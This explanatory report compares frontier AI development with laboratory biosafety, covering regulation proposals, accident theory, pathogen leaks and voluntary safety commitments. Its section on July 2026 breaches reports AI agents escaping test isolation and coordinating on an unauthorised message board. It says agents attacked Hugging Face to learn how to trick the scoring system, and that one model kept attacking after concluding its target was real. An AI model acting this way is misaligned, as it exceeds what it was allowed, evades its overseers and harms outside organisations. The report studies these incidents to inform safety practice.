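Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the second requires its rivals' agreement, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually harm customers.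 Well-meaning companies may therefore not be free to agree to slow down together.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* (Diario TI) give the details.

| Principle | What the law would require |
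|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders for dangers such as biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, with a government power to block release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly the same access as an employee for outside evaluators at every frontier company |
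| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones, except in safety work |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or release of models above set capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match |

The rules would cover only frontier companies. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power and would have an agency set the thresholds. He proposed no figures.

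He wants a law because voluntary restraint cannot bind everyone. Stanton quotes him as writing that even if Anthropic and most other companies behaved safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. The two-firm example shows the same weakness, and how a law could help without changing anyone's motives. Firms with an *L* of 20 always choose speed. But if each knew it would pay a penalty of 3.4, about a third of the prize, for being fast, it would do better to choose care whatever the other did. If inspectors caught only half of the fast firms, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

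### What Anthropic did without a law

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

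Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

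Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition shortens the wait. Some of it may have other causes, since Anthropic has never tried such a wait before and might reasonably start small. But the company would lose little by trying a longer one if its rivals were waiting too.

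The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. He had compared the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading the second essay, he thought slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison.

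Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the low end of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. These totals don't measure the actual delay, because a company can keep working with its older models while it waits. But if the assumption is roughly right, the voluntary measure falls far short of Amodei's target, while the legal one might reach it.

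### OpenAI's proposal and the problem of information

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. They also defended competition, saying that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The race model would favour a merger of the leading developers, but a merger would lose those benefits.

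The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants companies to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass each capability threshold. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and it thinks every frontier developer should make the same commitment. It also says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Two firms with an *L* of 100 would face the same uncertainty. OpenAI adds that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company hopes that common standards would stop faster competitors from gaining an advantage over companies that take longer to test and secure their systems.

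OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and plans to publish its own progress on this measure. Publishing this could help outsiders enforce a common limit. But without such a limit, competitors would learn from it how far ahead or behind they are, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge often makes a race more dangerous. Information about a rival's precautions, by contrast, can give a cautious firm the assurance it needs. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that assurance without revealing to competitors how capable each company's models are.

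### Candour or self-interest?

One reading of these statements is that the developers understand the pressure better than anyone and are candidly asking for rules that would restrict them. The other is that they want rules that favour them. Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an openly cynical opinion piece, advises readers to ask where a company's interests lie. It notes that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and claims that the evaluators in Amodei's plan would come from organisations with financial or personal ties to the company. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who thinks the plan would let established companies write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about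 controlling the officials who could shut AI down, though he says a great deal about controlling AI itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Some of the terms don't fit this reading well. A company seeking protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield firms that obey the rules from lawsuits. Thezvi reports that Amodei opposes both and wants a federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed. The exemption for smaller companies also weakens Le Pogam's objection, although a start-up that reached the frontier would face rules its established rivals had helped shape. The complaint about evaluators is more serious, but it concerns who should do the checking. Congress could answer it by giving the work to a government agency, as Amodei's plan allows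 in the case of testing.

Other critics think the developers are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's*. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can build it safely, or why he expects Anthropic would notice and stop if he were wrong. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would not, competition is only part of the reason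 Anthropic keeps going.

A company's call for regulation is weak evidence of its motives, because a selfish company could write the same essay as a conscientious one. In the two-firm example, even firms with an *L* of zero would support a rule that made both careful, because each could then expect 4.95 instead of 4.5.

A company's conduct before any law exists is better evidence, because a selfish firm in the example would never be careful on its own. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models during the autumn, the last on 18 November. The delay also served Anthropic's own interests, since stronger protection for the weights protects its most valuable property. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the safety work by January. An extension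 would set Anthropic back more than the first six weeks did, particularly if Google continued to release models at the same rate.

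## Can careful developers prevent accidents?

Extra weeks of safety work, like those Anthropic gave itself in November, make an accident less likely but cannot rule one out. Accidents also happen to people who are trying to protect others. In April 1955 an American company, Cutter Laboratories, supplied a new polio vaccine made from virus it was supposed to have killed with formaldehyde. The vaccine had passed the required safety tests, but some batches still contained live virus. According to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, about 120,000 contaminated doses went mainly to schoolchildren. The vaccine and the infections that spread from it left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten.

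Care reduces the number of accidents because training, checklists and a colleague's second look prevent or catch many mistakes. But people still make occasional errors in tasks they know well, and the colleague who checks the work may make one too. Two failures that would each have been harmless alone can also combine to do serious damage.

Experience can even make people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this when she studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, but the shuttle kept returning safely, and they gradually came to accept the damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Conscientious people are vulnerable to it because each safe outcome looks like evidence that the hazard is small.

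### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in 1979 and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument suggested there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

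Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems with two features. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. The other is tight coupling, which means that one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into such a system, even if they are rare.

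Extra safety equipment may not solve the problem, because it adds more parts that can interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage these systems, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. He classed recombinant DNA research as complex and tightly coupled, and recommended restricting it.

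A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which all seemed safer than Perrow's theory would suggest. The group called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations trained constantly, had backups for people and equipment, and took small failures seriously. They also found a way round Perrow's conflict. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

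Perrow's theory predicts that a complex, tightly coupled laboratory will eventually have a serious accident even with excellent staff and management. The Berkeley research suggests that such a laboratory could avoid serious accidents for a very long time, and that investigators will usually find ignored warnings when one happens.

Civil aviation supports the more optimistic view. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet flying has become far safer since he wrote. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared how well the two theories explained the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected high-reliability theory to fit that history better, but he found a long series of near-disasters. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators mistook a test tape for a missile launch from Cuba. No nuclear weapon had gone off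 by accident, but we cannot tell from the record alone whether that was due to skill or luck.

Aviation also had the advantage that investigators could learn from hundreds of crashes, each terrible but limited. Society could not accept even a few accidental pandemics in order to learn how to prevent them. Carrier crews and air traffic controllers also repeat familiar operations thousands of times. Scientists who create a new virus and companies that train a new AI model are still finding out what they have made, so they have less experience to rely on and must learn mostly from small incidents and near misses.

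### How small risks add up

Suppose that each laboratory handling dangerous pathogens has a 0.1% chance of a serious escape in any year. This number is illustrative, not an estimate. A scientist could spend a whole career in such a laboratory and probably never see an escape. But if there are 50 laboratories operating for 20 years, that makes 1,000 laboratory-years. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one escape is

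1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

Halving each laboratory's annual risk would lower the total risk to about 39%, but also doubling the number of laboratories would bring it back to 63%. The total would fall to 1% only if each laboratory were about 100 times safer than in the original example.

An average can also hide one bad laboratory. Suppose 49 of the 50 laboratories cut their annual risk to 0.01%, while the other has an annual risk of 2%. The chance of at least one escape would still be about 39%, the same as if all 50 had only halved their risk.

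Real accidents are not fully independent, because laboratories buy the same equipment and copy each other's procedures. For the same average risk, shared flaws make it more likely both that several laboratories fail together and that none fails, so the 63% would be somewhat too high. An escape also would not necessarily start a pandemic, since most escapes infect only one person or nobody.

### The CDC in 2014

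The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exists to protect public health and has some of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. In June 2014 scientists in its bioterrorism response laboratory were testing a faster way to identify anthrax bacteria. They treated the bacteria with a chemical to kill them, saw no growth after 24 hours and sent the material to colleagues in laboratories with lower levels of protection. About a week later, somebody noticed bacteria growing on a plate still in the incubator. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, and many took antibiotics, but nobody fell ill. In its own report, the CDC mainly blamed the lack of a written plan that senior staff had approved. The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006.

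The CDC then disclosed a second accident. Earlier in 2014, one of its flu laboratories had contaminated a sample of a fairly mild bird flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, which discovered the problem in May after its chickens died. CDC flu scientists confirmed the mistake within days, but the agency's leaders did not hear about it for about six weeks. Investigators concluded that the scientist who prepared the sample had probably hurried. The work should have taken at least 90 minutes, but door records showed that it had taken 51.

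The CDC closed both laboratories for a time and tightened its procedures. That December, a technician might have handled live Ebola virus without enough protection because of a sample mix-up, but did not become ill. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) write in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* that the CDC's accidents contributed to the US government's decision to pause funding for some gain-of-function research.

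Most of these failures were simple. Staff skipped a step or used material without confirming that it was safe. Better management could have prevented this, so Perrow's theory adds little here. The six-week delay is more worrying for anyone who hopes a careful laboratory can learn from small incidents, because during that time the people who could change the agency's procedures did not know about the incident.

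### The 1977 influenza

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northeast China and soon spread around the world. It was mild and mostly affected people aged 26 or younger. H1N1 had last circulated in people twenty years earlier, so older people had some immunity to it.

Flu viruses change constantly as they spread, but the 1977 virus had hardly changed since about 1950. Rozo and Gronvall compared one of its surface proteins with the same protein in strains from 1948 to 1951, and found only four differences among the protein's 566 building blocks. The obvious explanation is that someone had preserved an old strain, probably in a freezer, and that it then got out.

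How it got out is still disputed. One possibility is an accident in a research laboratory. The World Health Organization rejected this at the time because laboratories in China and the Soviet Union, which had an obvious reason to deny an accident, said they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time.

Rozo and Gronvall think it more likely that a vaccine trial went wrong. Both countries were testing live vaccines, which contain weakened virus. Many samples from the outbreak grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that vaccine makers often produce when they weaken a virus. Nearly identical viruses also appeared in three places in China at almost the same time, which is hard to explain by a single laboratory leak. A leading Chinese virologist, C. M. Chu, reportedly told a colleague that the virus came from vaccine trials in which researchers had deliberately infected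 several thousand military recruits. His account is second-hand, but it fits the other evidence. Rozo and Gronvall consider a biological weapon unlikely, though they cannot rule it out.

Dhawan and colleagues are more confident, stating without qualification that an accidental release during laboratory activities caused the 1977 outbreak, although they too find a vaccine facility plausible. Rozo and Gronvall doubted that the case bore on modern research, partly because flu researchers in 1977 worked without modern safety rules and equipment. Furmanski (2015) argued that it did in a reply to them, *The 1977 H1N1 influenza virus reemergence demonstrated gain-of-function hazards*.

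The distinction between a vaccine trial and a laboratory leak matters for judging gain-of-function research, but less for judging good intentions. Either would have been an accident, and the vaccine researchers would have been trying to prevent an epidemic. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) begins with a small outbreak of swine flu, another H1N1 virus, at an American army base in 1976. The United States feared a pandemic and launched a nationwide vaccination programme. Several of these writers suspect that the alarm prompted researchers elsewhere to thaw an old strain. If so, the effort to prevent one pandemic helped to cause another.

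### Accidents that nobody reports

Nobody knows how often laboratory accidents happen. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported leaks from 1901 to 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 led to deaths. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, list 71 events, including some deliberate attacks, and call their list at best a "generously underestimated lower bound". An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71. Manheim and Lewis found the rest in press reports, government records and books, often because someone other than the laboratory had revealed them.

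Furmanski gives a much higher figure for 2010 alone, when the CDC received 96 reports of dangerous pathogens or toxins escaping containment inside approved American laboratories. Most such releases infect nobody, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But a list of outbreaks and known infections leaves out most of the small failures that a laboratory could learn from.

Manheim and Lewis explain why people keep quiet about accidents. A worker who reports one may take the blame even after following every rule, the laboratory may lose funding, and its government may be embarrassed. In 1979, a Soviet biological weapons plant at Sverdlovsk released anthrax after workers removed a clogged filter and did not replace it. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the real cause only 13 years later.

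Vaccine makers can also keep accidents quiet, even without a weapons programme's special reasons for secrecy. Wyeth, which also made the 1955 polio vaccine, was responsible for 37 cases of polio. Dhawan and colleagues say the report on these cases stayed hidden from health authorities and the public.

Under-reporting also distorts comparisons between countries and laboratories. Most events on Manheim and Lewis's list happened in the United States, but this may be because American journalists and campaigners can obtain official records. A laboratory that reports few accidents may be safe, or its staff may be afraid to report them. Some governments therefore make reporting compulsory.

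### The AI breaches of July 2026

AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems to learn which safeguards the models need. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that models in such tests had attacked real organisations. Both companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and were relying on isolation to keep the tests harmless. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

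| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations attacked | Mainly Hugging Face | Three organisations, not named |
| Earliest known sign | Late May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | April, when the earliest breach happened unnoticed |
| Who found the breach | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, whose alert on 19 July led it to the connection the next day | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July, by reviewing old tests |
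| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 30 July |

OpenAI's agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and reached the internet through software flaws that OpenAI had not known about. According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

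Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but did not identify the company behind it. OpenAI quickly admitted its role, a day after making the connection, but by then eight weeks had passed since its own staff first saw agents behaving in ways that should have worried them.

In early July, heavy activity by the agents brought down the shared service. The security team repaired it and removed the access the agents had gained, and the company resumed testing. But the people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely agrees, and says it should have responded faster to some early signs.

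High-reliability researchers would recognise this failure, in which one part of the company had information that another part needed. OpenAI had also built systems that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but the company could have had some monitoring running before the attack.

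Perrow's theory explains another part of what happened. A service that OpenAI provided for models to install software also let separate tests affect each other, which nobody had planned. OpenAI had tested the isolation and still called the test environment "highly isolated" in its first statement (OpenAI, 2026). Better monitoring might have stopped the attack in time, but it would not have revealed every flaw beforehand.

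METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 agent transcripts, but their agreement with the company did not cover how well its safeguards worked, the full extent of the breach or how well the company responded. OpenAI is the main source for the warnings in May and for what its managers knew. The company later paused some of its training.

Anthropic's failure had a more ordinary cause, a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the misunderstanding had left the connection open. Anthropic started looking for such problems only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents across six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It told Irregular on 27 July and tried to contact the three organisations the same day. The two it reached had not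 noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate would be excellent for most office work, but in those six runs models broke into three organisations. The runs were not independent, since four involved the same organisation. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software published by a model ran on 15 real computers.

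Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' values, because the models had reason to think their targets were part of the exercise. This is a fair description of how the attacks began, but it fits less well with what Claude Opus 4.7 did later. In all four of its runs, the model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it kept attacking. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

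### A virus does not plan its escape

A virus can evolve, but it can't plan an escape from a building. Engineers can test a filter against particles of a known size and expect it to keep working unless it wears out or somebody removes it. An AI agent may look for a way around a barrier that keeps it from completing a task, and isolation that contained an earlier model may not contain a more capable one.

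A virus does not look for another way out after someone replaces a broken filter, but AI agents can. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board on the day the company finished rebuilding its shared service.

This weakens a common argument for having several layers of protection. If three barriers each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. That calculation can be reasonable for a pathogen, provided that no single mistake or power cut can disable all three. But an AI agent can try repeatedly and keep whatever works. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success. If 1,200 agents each make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 70%. OpenAI's agents also shared what they found, so one agent's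 success could help the others.

The reason for an attack can also be hard to foresee. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Most agents had already got the answers they needed by cheating, but they expected that the scoring system might reject answers found this way. Greenblatt reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. According to OpenAI, its own version of the test did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A safety team listing reasons why an AI system might attack another company would probably not have thought of this one.

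In other ways AI accidents are easier to control. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, while nobody can call back a virus that has started to spread. Agents also leave detailed records, whereas the origin of the 1977 influenza is still disputed after almost fifty years.

Developers can also try to train a model to stay within its limits. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical". Another had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO". OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible. The closest equivalent in biology is the weakened *E. coli* of the 1970s.

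## Have voluntary safety commitments been kept?

The public has only OpenAI's word that it is training its models to behave more safely after the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the voluntary safeguards adopted by scientists and firms depend on promises like this, and they have now made enough of them in both biotechnology and AI for us to judge their record.

A fair test of whether companies have kept their safety commitments requires a promise specific enough that a company could clearly break it, such as a promise to publish safety tests before releasing a model. A promise to take safety seriously is too vague. The test also requires public evidence of what the company did and a judge other than the company.

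*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a stricter standard from political science, under which an organisation is accountable only if outsiders can observe its conduct and a competent body can both make it justify that conduct and impose consequences. Voluntary commitments almost by definition carry no such consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and judges the voluntary commitments of frontier AI developers to be the most weakly designed, although he also thinks they are what actually governs the most capable models. He acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgements.

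A company can disappoint people without breaking a safety promise, though critics sometimes treat any disappointing outcome as a broken one. A company breaks a promise if it acts against it while the promise still stands. It rewrites a promise if it announces new terms first, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its pledge to pause. Rewriting a promise is more honest than breaking it and can be sensible, since a rule from 2023 may suit the models of 2026 poorly. But a promise offers little protection if the company can change it as soon as it becomes burdensome. A company may also do everything it promised but publish nothing about it, so outsiders cannot tell it apart from a company that did nothing.

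### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to let people inside and outside the company probe their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do.

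In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they drew from the wording of the eight commitments. The commitment on weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. A company got one point for an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

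The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, equivalent to four. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks, so it was possible to keep and document most of them.

Companies did worst by far on protecting their model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%. This is worrying because many other safeguards fail if someone steals the weights.

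However, the scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Silence about security is the easiest to justify, because a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

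The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues relied only on what companies had written about themselves, and their search covered work from the beginning of 2023, months before anyone signed, so a company could score well for things it was already doing. The researchers want future commitments to make clear whether companies changed their behaviour, and suggest that each signatory publish a report after six months.

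Some of the wording would have been hard to assess even with full access to the companies. One indicator, for example, is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, which is open to dispute. The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so a company that never built such a model could have ignored the whole document without breaking it. The version for the September signatories instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The study showed that companies had documented about half of what they promised, but the promises were too loose for it to show that any company had broken one.

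### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included some of the White House signatories and companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

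Anyone can check whether a company published its safety framework on time, and the results were mixed. xAI had only a draft for the Paris summit and published the finished version that August. The *International AI Safety Report* counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in late 2025. If that count was nearly complete, several of the original 16 companies still had none about nine months after the deadline. But the number with frameworks was growing quickly, and a public deadline may have helped.

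The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous is much harder to test. Each company sets its own danger thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and can revise them later. A company that never halts development might have excellent safeguards or very high thresholds.

People also disagreed about whether companies had kept their promises on transparency. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published a detailed account of the safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments because it had tested the model and did eventually publish. Its critics thought a report was of little use to people who were already using the model. The companies had not appointed anyone to settle such disputes.

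### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The accord is one page long, and Trump described its approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

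Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and is responsible for getting problems fixed.

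External auditors are an improvement on 2023, when the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. But the accord does not create a common auditor or set a testing method, so an audit might involve months of examining models at one company and only a reading of the policies at another. The auditors also report to the board of the company they are auditing, so the public may have no more evidence than before.

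The accord's original text was vague about timing, but the signatories agreed on some dates when they met US officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those dates.

| Deadline | What SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls on how their models behave |
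| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

The accord has no record yet, but most of these promises are specific enough that a breach would be clear. A company without an auditor by the new year, for example, will have broken its promise. The promise of a board review is weaker, because a company that aims to hold the meeting but doesn't has arguably kept its word.

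A promise like this can also have legal effects that its signatories did not agree to. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. In a negligence case, a court often asks what a reasonable company would have done. If six leading developers have promised to hire auditors, a developer without one may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

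### Voluntary testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand access and depends on developers' goodwill. They credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. In an official statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British government says that the institute has tested more than 30 models and that its findings have led developers to make changes before release.

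This is probably the best evidence in AI that a voluntary arrangement can reduce risk, because developers let outsiders look for faults and then fixed some of them. But nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how often developers cooperate. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it is testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

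One gap did become public that September. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on the 1st without giving it to the institute for testing. The *Financial Times* broke the story, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so Anthropic had not rejected outside testing altogether. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

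Anthropic has said little about its reasons. It declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's story. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a republished Bloomberg report, says the company did not give the institute an explanation either. The launch announcement comes closest to an explanation. As the technology website tbreak summarises it, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, and Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The institute confirmed in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic had said at the time of the release that nobody outside the United States had the model.

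Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. Minval Politika stresses that this was unconfirmed, but the suspicion was reasonable because in June the US government had placed export controls on two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When it lifted them, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations first, with government approval.

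Later in September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to a *Politico* report described in Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official told *Politico* that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all of them, so his announcement did not settle whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

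Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it had agreed with the institute. In its letter, the institute mentioned "long-standing arrangements" to test models from major developers, but did not say they covered every model. On this evidence, Anthropic seems to have withheld something it had usually given voluntarily. If it did so because its own government had asked, its intentions towards the institute made little difference. A voluntary arrangement can fail if a more powerful third party objects, even when both sides want to continue it.

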